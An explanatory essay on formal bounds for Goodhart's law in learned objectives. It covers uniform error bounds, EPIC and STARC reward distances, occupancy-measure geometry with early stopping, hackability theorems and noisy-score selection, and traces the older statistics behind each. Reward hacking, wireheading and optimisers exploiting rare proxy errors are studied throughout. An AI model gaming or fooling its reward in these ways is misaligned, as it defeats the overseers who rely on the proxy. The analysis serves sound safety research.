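# Formal bounds on Goodhart's law for learned objectives: what they prove, where the mathematics comes from, and who claims it as new

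## What a bound on Goodhart's law would say

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. It began as a remark about monetary policy and is now a standard description of what goes wrong when someone optimises a stand-in for what they want. Since about 2018, researchers, many of them working on AI, have tried to formalise the law by proving limits on how far the stand-in and the real goal can diverge under optimisation.

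Several families of bounds on Goodhart's law exist, each with its own assumptions, but none has become the standard one. Most rest on mathematics much older than the papers that present them. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) sort the earlier formal work into papers on reinforcement learning (training by reward), papers on supervised learning (training on labelled examples), and papers that assume nothing about how the learning happens. They find no central theorem that the three groups share.

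### A remark about money

In the early 1970s central banks began to use monetary targets to control inflation. Each bank tended to choose the measure of the money supply that had until then kept the steadiest relationship with national income. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and the breakdowns looked most extreme for the measures the banks had chosen. This history comes from *Goodhart's law* (2018), an unsigned first-person account that appears to be by the British economist Charles Goodhart. At a conference in Sydney in July 1975, Goodhart commented that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once somebody puts pressure on it for control purposes. The Reserve Bank of Australia, which published the proceedings, identifies his paper "Problems of Monetary Management: The U.K. Experience" as the first reference to the law.

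Part of the pattern Goodhart noticed would appear even if nobody changed their behaviour. If a bank picks the series that happened to look steadiest in past data, that series will probably look less steady in new data, because some of its good record was luck. The rest of the pattern may well have come from people changing their behaviour. Goodhart did not separate the two causes in his remark, and he did not mean it to be taken very seriously. The first-person account describes the remark as humorous and based on limited observation, and Radix UK's *Big data* quotes him calling it "a throwaway line in a speech".

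The familiar wording came two decades later. Hoskin (1996), in *The ‘awful idea of accountability’*, stated the law as "every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure". The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern reworded it in *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), a paper on audit in British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

Goodhart and Strathern both state the law without saying how much anyone loses, and the relationship between a proxy and a goal can collapse without doing harm. Majka and El-Mhamdi prove this for a case in which the goal and the proxy's error both follow normal distributions and the goal varies more than the error. If only candidates whose proxy score passes a threshold are kept, then as the threshold rises, the correlation between score and goal among them shrinks towards zero, while the average value of the goal rises without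 limit. They call this "benign" Goodhart. A designer who wants good outcomes cares far more about the average than about the correlation, so a useful bound has to concern the value of the goal.

### The quantities in a bound

The *true objective*, J, is what the designer wants to achieve. J(x) is the true value of a single candidate x, such as an answer, a plan or a job applicant. J is usually impossible or very hard to measure directly, so people optimise a measurable *proxy*, Ĵ, instead.

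OpenAI gives a typical example of a true objective and its proxy in a post about its own practice. The true objective is something like how helpful or accurate an answer is, which takes a careful person to judge. The proxy is the output of a reward model, a second model that the company trains to predict which answers people prefer. A proxy fitted to data in this way is a *learned objective*. OpenAI adds that human preferences can themselves miss what people really care about, but sets that problem aside. The theorems don't address it either, because they take some J as given and cannot show whether it was the right one.

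The *error* for one candidate is the proxy minus the true objective, e(x) = Ĵ(x) − J(x). To describe what optimisation does to the error one also needs a starting point. The *base policy*, π₀, is the distribution of behaviour before optimisation, for example the answers a model produces before anyone filters them. Optimisation turns it into a new distribution π. If J(π) and Ĵ(π) are the averages under π, the *gap* is how much more the proxy improves than the true objective:

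gap = [Ĵ(π) − Ĵ(π₀)] − [J(π) − J(π₀)]

Rearranging the terms shows that the gap equals the average error under π minus the average error under π₀. A proxy that scores every candidate ten points too high therefore has a gap of zero. The gap is positive when the average error grows as behaviour moves from π₀ to π.

*Regret* is the true value lost compared with optimising J itself. Suppose a filter raises the average score by 3 points and the average true value by 2, so the gap is 1. If optimising J directly would have raised the true value by 2.1, the regret is only 0.1. If it would have raised it by 10, the regret is 8, though the gap is still 1. A theorem that bounds one of these quantities may therefore leave the other unbounded.

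In the position paper *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) use a close relative of regret that they call excess error. Training theory offers ways to bound how far a trained model falls short on its training objective. They point out that these bounds don't carry over to the true objective, where the shortfall can in principle be arbitrarily large even when the model is nearly optimal for the proxy.

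*Optimisation pressure* is how strongly something selects behaviour for the proxy, and authors measure it in different ways. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, imagine a regulator who permits only states whose proxy value reaches a threshold. Majka and El-Mhamdi let such a threshold go to infinity. OpenAI uses two measures. One is the number of samples in *best-of-N*, which draws N candidates from the base policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The other is KL divergence, which measures distance from the base policy. Two methods with the same KL divergence need not give the same results, since OpenAI reports that, for small amounts of optimisation, best-of-N makes better use of each unit of KL than reinforcement learning does.

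A bound on Goodhart's law is an inequality that limits the gap or the regret by some function of how large the error is and how much pressure the optimiser applies. No bound can be proved without an assumption about the error, because the proxy could otherwise be wrong by any amount at exactly the candidate that optimisation picks. Some theorems instead show that no useful bound exists under a given assumption.

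It is reasonable to worry that nobody can check such an assumption. Maier and colleagues argue that because nobody can write the true objective down formally, nobody can know how often the error takes extreme values, and so nobody can predict when further optimisation will start to do harm. They conclude that harm is a plausible default for general-purpose AI and that developers need a limit on optimisation. Their conclusion is broader than the theorems they rely on, which, as they acknowledge, cover particular families of distributions. People can also learn something about the error by carefully grading a batch of outputs, even when they cannot write down the rule they grade by. This doesn't remove the worry, because the errors that matter most under strong optimisation are rare, and a batch of ordinary size may contain none of them.

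Maier and colleagues, among others, use "learned objective" in a second sense, to mean the goal that a trained system itself comes to pursue, which may differ from the objective its developers trained it on. In one of their examples, a vision model learns to recognise insects from correctly labelled natural photographs, but it relies on the foliage in the background and fails when an insect appears somewhere unusual. Unless otherwise stated, the theorems on Goodhart's law concern the fitted proxy. To apply one to the goals of a trained system, somebody must also treat whatever the system pursues as a further proxy and argue that a single function describes it.

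### Four ways for a proxy to fail

Manheim and Garrabrant divide Goodhart's law into four mechanisms, building on an earlier post by Garrabrant. They stress that the mechanisms often occur together.

*Regressional* Goodhart is the simplest kind. The proxy equals the goal plus random noise, so selecting for a high score also selects for high noise, and the selected items turn out worse than their scores. This holds when the noise is independent of the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant's claim that the effect is unavoidable for any inexact measure is slightly too strong. By Majka and El-Mhamdi's formula for the normal case, the selected items' true value can match or exceed their scores if the error tends strongly enough to be low where the goal is high.

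In *extremal* Goodhart, selection pushes into a region where the usual relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds. For example, a wind gauge may read too low in winds stronger than it was designed for. Or an analyst might fit a straight line to a short range of a curve, where it fits well enough, and then use it to pick candidates far outside that range.

Both of these can arise just from selecting among existing states, whereas *causal* Goodhart requires someone to intervene. A planner with an accurate model of wind speeds builds many windmills, and the windmills change the wind. A teacher who alters grades raises the measure without improving learning. The failure can occur even when the planner or teacher knows exactly how the measure and the goal were related beforehand, because the action itself breaks the relationship.

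*Adversarial* Goodhart involves another agent with its own goals. The usual example, possibly apocryphal, is that the British authorities in colonial India paid a bounty for dead cobras and people responded by breeding cobras. Manheim and Garrabrant also put the case closest to Campbell's law in this category. Campbell's law claims that the more people rely on a social indicator to make decisions, the more others will corrupt it.

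Most of the bounds for learned objectives address the regressional and extremal cases. Results on noisy scores are regressional because they treat the error as random and calculate how much of a winning score is luck. Bounds that depend on distance from the base policy address the extremal case, because they limit how far selection can move from the region where the proxy's past performance was known. Theorems about error with very frequent extreme values fall between the two, because they still model the proxy as goal plus noise, but strong selection can behave quite differently. Other bounds assume that the proxy stays close to the goal for every possible policy. These hold regardless of the mechanism, but the assumption is hard to justify.

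The causal and adversarial cases get less attention. A bound that starts from the error under the base policy can still hold after an intervention only if J and Ĵ already account for the intervention's consequences. If the intervention changes the error, a record of past errors gives no guarantee. Majka and El-Mhamdi leave adversaries to future work. Economic models of incentives come closer to the adversarial case, since they include a worker who knows what the employer measures and responds to it.

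### An example with numbers

One small example is enough to try each family of bound on. A language model answers a question many times. Under the base policy the true value J of an answer has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A reward model scores each answer, and its score is the true value plus an error:

Ĵ = J + e

The error is normally distributed and independent of J, with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5. Someone draws 256 answers and keeps the one with the highest score.

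By most standards this is a good proxy, because its correlation with the true value is about 0.89 across ordinary answers. The procedure is also realistic. OpenAI reports that a best-of-64 version of WebGPT, its web-browsing question-answering model, outperformed the version trained with reinforcement learning.

A designer would want to know how far the winner's score overstates its true value, how much true value the procedure loses compared with picking the truly best of the 256 answers, and whether drawing more than 256 could make things worse. The set-up does not specify the shape of J's distribution. A normal distribution is the natural first choice, though some bounds can be proved without assuming a shape.

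The example favors the proxy because the error has thin tails and is unrelated to the goal, and neither the world nor any adversary reacts to the selection. It is therefore a good test of how tight a bound is, but it cannot show whether the bound's assumptions are realistic for an actual reward model.

### What counts as a precedent

Saying that a theorem on Goodhart's law "was already known" can mean different things. In the strongest sense, older work contains the same inequality or formula, and the newer result follows by renaming the symbols, with perhaps a line or two of algebra. Part of Majka and El-Mhamdi's normal case was already known in this sense. They derive the rate at which the goal rises as the selection threshold rises, and the coefficient in their formula is the covariance of goal and proxy divided by the variance of the proxy. This is the slope of an ordinary regression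 line, which standard statistics textbooks give. Their result on correlation takes further work to derive.

A looser precedent uses the same model without proving the same theorem. An employer who pays for the part of a job that can be counted and a developer who trains on the part of a task that can be scored may face the same equations under different names, even if economists and computer scientists prove different things about them. Majka and El-Mhamdi point to one such link, describing a framework by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell as inspired by incomplete contracting, the economics of agreements that leave some contingencies unwritten.

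An earlier source and a later theorem often share only the idea. Manheim and Garrabrant say that Campbell's law arguably has precedence over Goodhart's, for example, but neither Campbell's law nor Goodhart's own remark contains any mathematics for a later theorem to repeat.

A paper can draw on earlier work without citing it. The reference list of *'Improving ratings'* includes Hoskin's essay "and references therein" but has no entry for Goodhart, although the paper's famous sentence plainly descends from his remark by way of Hoskin. Two people can also reach the same inequality independently. An older theorem that implies a newer one is good evidence that the mathematics is not new, but showing that the newer result was taken from the older one requires further evidence, such as a citation or an acknowledgement.

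## Bounds when the proxy is close to the goal everywhere

The simplest bound assumes that the proxy never errs by more than some amount ε, in either direction, on any outcome. Write x* for the outcome with the highest true value and x̂ for the one with the highest proxy score. Then:

J(x*) ≤ Ĵ(x*) + ε

Ĵ(x*) + ε ≤ Ĵ(x̂) + ε

Ĵ(x̂) + ε ≤ J(x̂) + 2ε

The outer lines use the limit on the error, and the middle line holds because x̂ has the top score. Together they show that optimising the proxy loses at most 2ε of true value. The gap also cannot exceed 2ε, because the average error stays between −ε and ε however behaviour changes. Neither limit grows with optimisation pressure.

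The constant 2 is the smallest possible. If one outcome is worth 2ε and another is worth 0, a proxy that scores both at ε satisfies the assumption, and an optimiser that chooses the second outcome loses 2ε.

The bound is weak in the example of the 256 answers. The error there follows a normal distribution, so no finite ε covers every possible answer. Among the 256 answers actually drawn, the largest error is typically about 1.5, or three standard deviations, which gives a bound of 3. But if true values are normal too, the best of 256 answers beats an average one by only about 2.8, so the bound allows the winner to be slightly worse than an answer picked at random.

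### The same argument in older fields

Statistical learning theory uses the same three-line proof. There, the true objective is a prediction rule's accuracy on all future cases, and the proxy is its accuracy on the training data. If the two differ by at most ε for every rule under consideration, then the rule that is most accurate on the training data has accuracy on future cases within 2ε of the best rule's. This textbook argument is a direct precedent for the bound, and the study of when such a uniform ε exists goes back to Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis. The assumption is much easier to defend in learning theory because the training cases come from the same distribution as the future ones, so ε shrinks as data accumulate. By contrast, more data improve a reward model mainly on behaviour like that in the data, and optimisation moves behaviour away from it.

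A version of this bound exists for reinforcement learning, which models the world as a *Markov decision process* with states, actions, probabilities for how each action changes the state, and a reward for each action in each state. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor γ, which is below 1. Many methods estimate the value of every state, meaning the total discounted reward the best policy would collect from there, and then take whichever action looks best on those estimates. Singh and Yee (1994) proved in *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions* that if every estimate is within ε of the true value, this greedy policy collects at most 2γε/(1 − γ) less than the best policy.

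Their proof considers the state with the largest loss, L. The greedy action there looked at least as good as the best one, so the mistake on that step adds at most 2γε to the loss. Later steps add at most γL. Hence L ≤ 2γε + γL, which rearranges to the bound. Singh and Yee credit the result to a 1987 book by Dimitri Bertsekas and say that theirs is tighter by a factor of γ.

One of their corollaries comes closest to Goodhart's law. It allows the rewards themselves to be wrong by up to α per step, and the bound becomes (2γε + 2α)/(1 − γ). If an agent perfectly optimises a slightly wrong reward, its value estimates are off by at most α/(1 − γ). Substituting this for ε gives a regret of at most 2α/(1 − γ)². Applying the three-line argument to whole policies gives a tighter bound. Any policy's total proxy reward and total true reward differ by at most α/(1 − γ), so the regret is at most 2α/(1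 − γ). With γ = 0.99 and α = 0.01, the corollary gives 200 and the direct argument gives 2. The older result therefore implies that a reward that is slightly wrong everywhere does limited harm, but its bound is much looser.

Singh and Yee warn that a policy can lose little discounted reward and still be far from success. If γ is small, a policy that never reaches its goal can score almost as well as one that goes straight to it. They also acknowledge that ε can't be computed directly, since that would require the true values, but they show how to bound it from quantities the learning algorithm already produces. A designer with a proxy cannot use this method, because it requires the true rewards.

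Later work on robust planning made the same assumption about rewards. According to *Correlated Proxies* (2024), a paper on defining reward hacking, this work considered proxies within a constant of the true reward for every state and action.

### A split into three parts

*Bounding Goodhart’s Law*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, brought this argument to Goodhart's law explicitly. Its author asks whether a reward function that is only slightly wrong can produce an arbitrarily bad policy. The answer is no, for a suitable meaning of "slightly". Let π* be the best policy by the true objective and π̂ the policy somebody obtained from the proxy. The regret splits into three terms:

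J(π*) − J(π̂) = [J(π*) − Ĵ(π*)] + [Ĵ(π*) − Ĵ(π̂)] + [Ĵ(π̂) − J(π̂)]

The first term is the amount by which the proxy underrates the best policy. The second is the amount by which π̂ falls short on the proxy, which is never positive if π̂ is optimal for the proxy. The third is the amount by which the proxy overrates π̂. The post's three conditions set upper bounds on these terms, and the sum of those bounds is an upper bound on the regret. For a uniform error of ε, this bound is again 2ε.

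The split also shows that a uniform limit is stronger than the result needs. The proxy may underrate, by any amount, states that the best policy never visits, and it may overrate states that π̂ never visits. The author concludes that a designer who lacks information should err on the side of low scores. The condition on overrated states is hard to meet, because optimisation steers π̂ towards states with high scores, and some of those scores are high by mistake.

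The bound holds even if π* is not optimal. If π* is a human demonstrator's policy, the bound limits how much worse than the human the trained system can be. The author sketches a training loop based on this, which fits a reward that does not underrate what humans do, trains a policy on that reward, lowers the reward on whatever the policy does, and repeats. The author calls this a very flawed proposal and offers it only to illustrate how one might use the bound.

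In the comments, Abram Demski objects that uniform bounds seem very unrealistic in many cases. He thinks it more plausible that the error is low on average over plans that people might come up with, but very high in a few cases such as wireheading, where a system fools its proxy completely. A maximiser may choose those cases, so the guarantee would not hold for it. He expects better results from quantilizers, which choose at random from the top fraction of a base distribution instead of taking the maximum.

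Another commenter, evidently Manheim, adds that the result assumes a correct model of the environment and no adversary, and so applies only to regressional Goodhart. He is right that it assumes a correct model. But the inequality does not involve random noise, and it would also cover extreme outcomes if the proxy were accurate there, which it usually isn't.

### Distances between reward functions

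A uniform ε is also a poor measure of how different two reward functions are. Doubling every reward changes no decision, but the difference between the original and doubled functions can be very large. A tiny reward function and its negative differ by a tiny ε but rank all policies in opposite orders. *Potential shaping*, which adds a bonus for entering a state and takes it back, suitably discounted, on leaving, can change every individual reward without changing which policy is best.

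Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, proposed a distance called EPIC that ignores such changes. EPIC first converts each reward function to a standard form that removes any shaping, then computes the correlation ρ between the two standard forms over a chosen distribution of transitions (a state, an action and the next state). The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), which is 0 for rewards that differ only by shaping and positive scaling, and never more than 1. The example of the 256 answers has only one decision, so shaping plays no part, and the correlation of 0.89 gives a distance of about 0.23.

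Their main theorem limits the true reward lost by following the policy that is optimal for the proxy:

regret ≤ 16 K ‖R‖ D / (1 − γ)

Here D is the EPIC distance and ‖R‖ is the typical size of the true reward. K measures how well the chosen distribution covers the behaviour of the two optimal policies. It must be large enough that neither policy makes any transition more than K times as often as that transition occurs under the distribution. Gleave and colleagues cite Singh and Yee for an argument similar to the one behind this bound.

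The regret goes to zero as the distance does, but the constants in the bound are large. With 256 equally weighted answers to choose from, K is 256 and the bound on regret is about 940, even though the best and worst answers differ by less than 6.

In *STARC*, Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) object that EPIC compares regret with the wrong quantity. They argue that regret should be measured as a share of the difference in return between the best and worst policies in the environment, since a loss of 5 matters little if returns range over 1,000 and a great deal if they range over 6. They prove that EPIC gives no bound of this kind, whatever the environment's dynamics. Their own distances remove shaping, along with any differences in how a reward is spread over possible next states that leave the expected reward unchanged. They then rescale both rewards and measure the distance between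 them.

For any STARC distance d there is a constant U such that, whenever the proxy ranks policy π₂ at least as high as π₁,

J(π₁) − J(π₂) ≤ U · (max J − min J) · d

This upper bound covers every pair of policies, so it applies even if the optimiser never reaches an optimum. Skalse and colleagues also prove a matching lower bound, which says that for some pair of policies that the proxy ranks this way, the loss is at least another constant times the same quantity. Any other distance with both bounds can differ from theirs only by constant factors. Gleave and colleagues had pointed out that no distance can bound regret from below in all environments, because in some environments nothing the agent does matters. The lower bound is consistent with this because a STARC distance depends on the environment.

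In tests on 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments, a STARC distance had a correlation of 0.856 with regret, against 0.778 for EPIC. The authors also tried it on a simulated robot arm, where they had to estimate the distance from samples. Two equivalent rewards, whose true distance is 0, came out at about 0.9, while a reward and its exact opposite came out at about 1.7. The estimates still put the rewards in the right order, but with a distance like 0.9, the inequality gives little information about regret.

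### Why the path turns harmful

A small distance between the proxy and the goal limits the damage but doesn't explain why true reward so often rises before it falls. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues explain this geometrically in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023).

A policy's *occupancy measure*, η, lists how often the policy takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. The policy's total reward, J, is the sum of each frequency times the matching reward, so J is a linear function of η. The occupancy measures that policies can achieve form a convex polytope, a solid with flat faces, and its corners all belong to policies that never randomise. With one state and three actions, for example, the polytope is a triangle.

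A reward function then corresponds to a direction in this space. θ is the angle between the directions of the proxy and the true reward, after removing the parts of each reward that no choice of policy can affect. This angle is one of the STARC distances in a different form, and the economist George Baker's model of incentive contracts uses a similar angle. In the example with 256 answers, the cosine of θ is the correlation, so a correlation of 0.89 means an angle of about 27 degrees.

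Suppose an optimiser follows *steepest ascent*, always moving in the direction that raises the proxy fastest. From inside the polytope it moves straight along the proxy's direction, and the true reward also rises as long as θ is under 90 degrees. When it reaches a face, it continues along the face in whichever available direction raises the proxy fastest. If that direction makes an angle of more than 90 degrees with the true reward, the true reward falls while the proxy keeps rising. Each further face turns the path further from the proxy's direction, so the true reward becomes more likely to fall as optimisation continues.

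The stopping rule follows from the same picture. Let φ be the angle between the current direction of travel and the proxy's direction. The designer knows only that the true reward's direction lies within θ of the proxy's. In the worst case, it is at an angle of φ + θ from the direction of travel, so the true reward falls once φ + θ exceeds 90 degrees, or equivalently once cos φ < sin θ. Since cos φ is the proxy's gain per unit of distance, as a fraction of its gain on the first straight segment of the path, the optimiser should stop when that fraction drops below sin θ. (The paper's pseudocode appears to reverse this inequality.) Karwowski and colleagues prove that stopping there prevents any drop in true reward, provided θ is an upper bound on the angle between the proxy and the true reward. If the proxy's gain per unit of distance never increases along the path, as under steepest ascent,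 no other stopping point on the path has a better worst case.

For an angle of 27 degrees, sin θ is about 0.45, so the rule stops the optimiser once its rate of gain falls below 45% of the initial rate. An optimiser that starts with equal probability on all 256 answers and shifts it by steepest ascent eliminates the lowest-scoring answers first. It reaches the threshold after eliminating roughly the lower half, with its probability still spread over more than a hundred answers. Stopping this early is needed to guard against a fall in any true reward within 27 degrees, even though most of those rewards would have kept rising.

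They also bound the regret of a policy reached by steepest ascent. When both rewards are scaled to length 1, the regret is at most the diameter of the polytope minus cos θ times the distance travelled. This bound is weak because the true rewards of any two policies already differ by at most the diameter.

To see how common the problem is, Karwowski and colleagues trained agents in grid worlds, random environments and tree-shaped environments, collecting about 30,400 data points. They made each proxy by blending the true reward with a randomly drawn one. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true reward rose and then fell. Early stopping prevented all of these drops, but it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the type and size of environment. Most runs had no drop to prevent, so much of this loss presumably came from stopping runs that could have continued without one.

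The guarantee depends on the estimate of the angle θ. If the designer underestimates it, the outcome can be as bad as with no rule at all, while an overestimate only makes the optimiser stop too soon. The paper suggests that expert judgements of the true reward could help estimate the angle. The exact method is also impractical in large environments, because the number of corners grows exponentially with the number of states, and the experiments used two standard training methods that approximate steepest ascent.

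### When no improvement can hurt

A designer might prefer a proxy that needs no stopping rule because raising its score never lowers the true reward. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls a proxy and a true reward *hackable* if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders, and *unhackable* otherwise. Ties do not count as disagreement. Whether a pair of rewards is hackable depends on which policies are available.

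Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, where each clean room is worth 1 to the owner. The proxy rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom but ignores the kitchen. If the robot either cleans a room or doesn't, this pair of rewards is unhackable. It becomes hackable if the proxy rewards only the attic, because cleaning the attic alone then scores higher on the proxy than cleaning both other rooms.

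Even the safe version fails when policies can randomise. For example, one policy might clean only the attic, with probability 0.6, while another always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic with probability 0.5. The proxy ranks the first policy higher, at 0.6 against 0.5, but its true value is lower, at 0.6 against 1.5.

The main theorem shows that this happens in general. It covers any set of policies that contains an *open set*, meaning that the set includes some policy and every policy with slightly different action probabilities. On such a set, an unhackable pair must either rank all policies identically or include a reward that is the same for every policy. This follows from the geometry on the previous pages. Unless two rewards point in exactly the same direction, some small step raises one and lowers the other, and an open set contains the policy that this step reaches.

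The theorem covers the set of stationary policies (those whose action probabilities depend only on the current state), the set of policies within any fixed margin of optimal, and the set of nearly deterministic policies. A separate, easier argument covers policies that can also depend on the past. The paper's abstract slightly overstates the result by saying that one reward in an unhackable pair must be constant, since the theorem also allows the two rewards to be equivalent.

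For finite sets of policies, by contrast, Skalse and colleagues prove that every reward has an unhackable partner that is neither constant nor equivalent to it. The theorem covers the set of all deterministic policies, which includes the cleaning robot's choices. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects a small oversight in it. The theorem fails if the occupancy measures of all the policies lie on one line, because a linear reward can only rank points on a line in one direction, in the opposite direction, or as all equal.

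The same paper studies an agent with the right reward but a wrong model of how the environment responds. According to Manheim's comment, the uniform bound leaves out this situation. Reversed rankings are again essentially unavoidable on large policy sets. The conditions that guarantee an unhackable reward on a finite set are not enough to guarantee a safe model.

These results are consistent with the 2ε bound, because hackability ignores the size of a disagreement. A proxy that reverses the order of two policies worth 5.00 and 5.01 is hackable, and so is one that leads to disaster. *Correlated Proxies* calls the definition clearly too restrictive. Skalse and colleagues call it arguably too strict and note that a hackable proxy need not lead to hacking in practice. Even so, they conclude that learned rewards are "almost certainly hackable, and so cannot be safely optimized". The claim that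 they are hackable is well supported, but it does not follow that they cannot be safely optimised, because optimising a hackable proxy that is within ε of the true reward everywhere still loses at most 2ε of true reward.

### Accurate on average

Developers observe a reward model's average error on test data, not its largest error, and the average can be low even when the largest error is very large. Suppose a reward model is exactly right about every answer except one, which the base policy produces once in 10,000 tries. That answer has a true value of −10 and a score of +10. All the others have true values between −3 and 3. The average absolute error is 20/10,000, or 0.002, and a test set of 1,000 answers would miss the bad one about 90% of the time. An optimiser that finds the top score will choose the bad answer, whose true value is 13 below that of the best answer.

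If the bad answer is a hundred times rarer, the average error drops to 0.00002, but full optimisation still loses 13. A low average error, however low, is therefore not enough by itself to rule out a large loss. Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2024), in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, call this failure an error-regret mismatch. The risk also depends heavily on optimisation pressure. At the bad answer's original frequency, best-of-256 would draw it about 2.5% of the time, and best-of-10,000 about 63%.

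An average error does give a guarantee if every outcome has a probability of at least p in the test data. No single error can then exceed the average error divided by p, and the regret is at most twice that. With p = 1/10,000, the example gives a limit of 40, which is correct though loose. A language model can write so many different answers that most have a vanishingly small probability, so no achievable average error would make the bound useful.

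Gleave and colleagues deliberately built a case like this, using a maze where the agent has to go around a wall to reach a goal. Their reward, called Mirage, matches the true reward everywhere except near one spot on the far side of the wall, where it is higher than at the goal. Mirage's EPIC distance from the true reward, measured on the movements of a random policy, was 0.017, compared with 0.036 for a reward model they had fitted by regression. Yet agents trained on Mirage scored −30.4 on the true reward, while agents trained on the regression model scored −5.5, close to the −5.2 from training on the true reward itself.

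Measuring the distance with an expert policy worked even worse, giving 0.00005, because that policy goes directly to the goal and almost never passes the mirage. The distance rose to 0.397 only when the authors mixed the two policies, so that the agent often got around the wall and then wandered.

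## Selecting on a noisy score

One can assume a distribution for the errors, instead of limiting their maximum or average, and calculate the average effect of selection. The simplest version treats the error as random noise, unrelated to the true value. A formula much older than Goodhart's remark then gives exact results for the example of the 256 answers.

### Why the score overrates the winner

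Suppose several candidates get unbiased scores, meaning that each candidate's score would average to its true value over repeated scorings. The top score will still tend to be too high, because a candidate can win by being good or by having a lucky error, and most winners have some of both.

Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof. Let w be the candidate with the highest score and b the one with the highest true value. Then:

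Ĵ(w) − J(w) ≥ Ĵ(w) − J(b) ≥ Ĵ(b) − J(b)

The first step holds because b has the highest true value, and the second because w has the highest score. The errors don't affect which candidate is b, so the error on the right averages zero. The winner's error therefore averages zero or more. The proof works for errors of any shape, even if they are correlated or larger for some candidates than others.

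An unbiased score has errors that average to zero over scorings of candidates with the same true value. Selection chooses candidates by their score, and errors among candidates with the same score need not average to zero.

### The normal case

If J and e are independent and both follow normal distributions, the size of the effect has an exact formula. Split the true value into a part that follows the score and a remainder r:

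J = E[J] + k(Ĵ − E[Ĵ]) + r

Choose k so that r is uncorrelated with the score, which requires k = Cov(J, Ĵ)/Var(Ĵ). Because the error is independent of the true value, the covariance is just Var(J), and the variance of the score is Var(J) + Var(e). For jointly normal variables, being uncorrelated implies being independent, so r averages zero at every score. Hence:

E[J | Ĵ = s] = E[J] + (s − E[Ĵ]) · Var(J)/(Var(J) + Var(e))

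In the example, Var(J) is 1 and Var(e) is 0.25, so the factor is 0.8. An answer that scores 2 has an expected true value of 1.6.

The winner's average score depends on the expected maximum of n normal draws. For standard normal draws with density φ and cumulative distribution Φ, this is the integral of x · n · Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹ · φ(x) over all x, which is 0.85 for three draws, 1.54 for ten and about 2.83 for 256. The scores in the example have a standard deviation of √1.25, or about 1.118, so the highest of 256 scores averages about 3.16.

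The draws are independent and the selection uses only the scores, so the formula applies to the winner as it does to any other answer with the same score. The winner's true value therefore averages 0.8 × 3.16, or about 2.53. Since both averages are zero before selection, the gap is about 0.63.

The truly best of the 256 answers has an average value of 2.83, so the regret is about 0.30. For the same example, the uniform bound allowed a loss of 3 and the EPIC bound a loss of about 940. The regret is much smaller than these bounds because it is an average rather than a worst case, and because calculating it relies on knowing the whole distribution.

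Drawing more answers raises both the true value and the gap, with the true value staying four times as large as the gap. With 60,000 draws, the winner's true value would average about 3.8 and the gap just under 1.

A reward model normally gives the same answer the same score every time. The randomness in its error comes from sampling the answers, each of which has its own error. Treating that error as independent noise requires the strong assumption that an answer's quality doesn't help predict how badly the reward model will misjudge it.

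### Four older versions of the formula

In the 1880s Francis Galton compared the heights of adult children with the average height of their parents. Children of unusually tall parents were, on average, only about two-thirds as far above the mean as their parents. This is *regression to the mean*, which gave the regression line its name. Galton's setting is slightly more general than the noisy score, because a parent's height is not the child's height plus noise. In both settings the slope is the covariance divided by the variance of the predictor, which reduces to the factor above when the noise is independent.

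Truman Kelley's 1920s formula for educational tests is the closest match. Kelley treated a pupil's test score as a true score plus an error, and defined the test's *reliability* as the share of the variance in scores that comes from true scores. He estimated the true score as a weighted average, weighting the observed score by the reliability and the group's average by one minus the reliability. If the group's average is 100 and the reliability is 0.8, a pupil who scores 130 gets an estimate of 124. With the symbols renamed, this is the formula above for an error that averages zero.

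Animal breeders use the same relationship for a selected group. The *breeder's equation* is R = h²S, where S is how far the selected parents' average on some trait exceeds the herd's, and R is how far their offspring's average exceeds it. The *heritability*, h², is the share of the trait's variance that comes from the genetic effects parents pass on. With a heritability of 0.3, parents who average 10 units above the herd have offspring who average 3 above it.

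Hubert Brogden, a psychologist who worked on personnel selection in the 1940s, gave a formula for the average gain per hire when an employer selects on a test. The gain is the correlation between test and job performance, times the standard deviation of performance, times the average standardised test score of the people hired. For the 256 answers, the formula again gives 2.53 (0.894 × 1 × 2.83). Brogden also showed that the gain, as a fraction of what perfect selection would achieve, equals the correlation, so the regret in the example is about 11% of 2.83.

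| Version | Score (Ĵ) | True objective (J) | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Galton's regression | Parents' average height | Adult child's height | Slope of about 2/3 |
| Kelley's formula | Observed test score | True score | Reliability |
| Breeder's equation | Parent's measured trait | Genetic value passed to offspring | Heritability, h² |
| Brogden's formula | Selection test score | Job performance | Correlation × SD of performance ÷ SD of test |

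Kelley's formula is the strongest kind of precedent for any later theorem about a normal goal with independent normal noise. Averaging this formula over the selected candidates gives the breeder's equation and Brogden's formula, so both cover best-of-N selection as well as thresholds.

### The winner's curse and the optimizer's curse

In an auction for an oil field, every company estimates the same unknown value. The company with the highest estimate usually bids the most, and its estimate is probably too high. Thaler (1988) credits three Atlantic Richfield engineers, Capen, Clapp and Campbell, with first discussing this *winner's curse* in 1971, although the economist Robert Wilson had considered the possibility in 1969. *On Competitive Bidding* quotes the engineers' hypothesis that "the highest bidder tends to be one who has overvalued the prize", tests it with a model, and finds that it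 holds much more generally.

Thaler suggests demonstrating this in a classroom by auctioning a jar of coins. The average bid will very probably be below the jar's value and the winning bid above it. Economists have argued over whether oil companies overpaid, because a bidder who understands the problem can bid less. Whether or not they overpaid, the highest estimate still tends to be too high. In the formula, Var(J) is zero because the true value is the same for every bidder, so all the variation between estimates is error.

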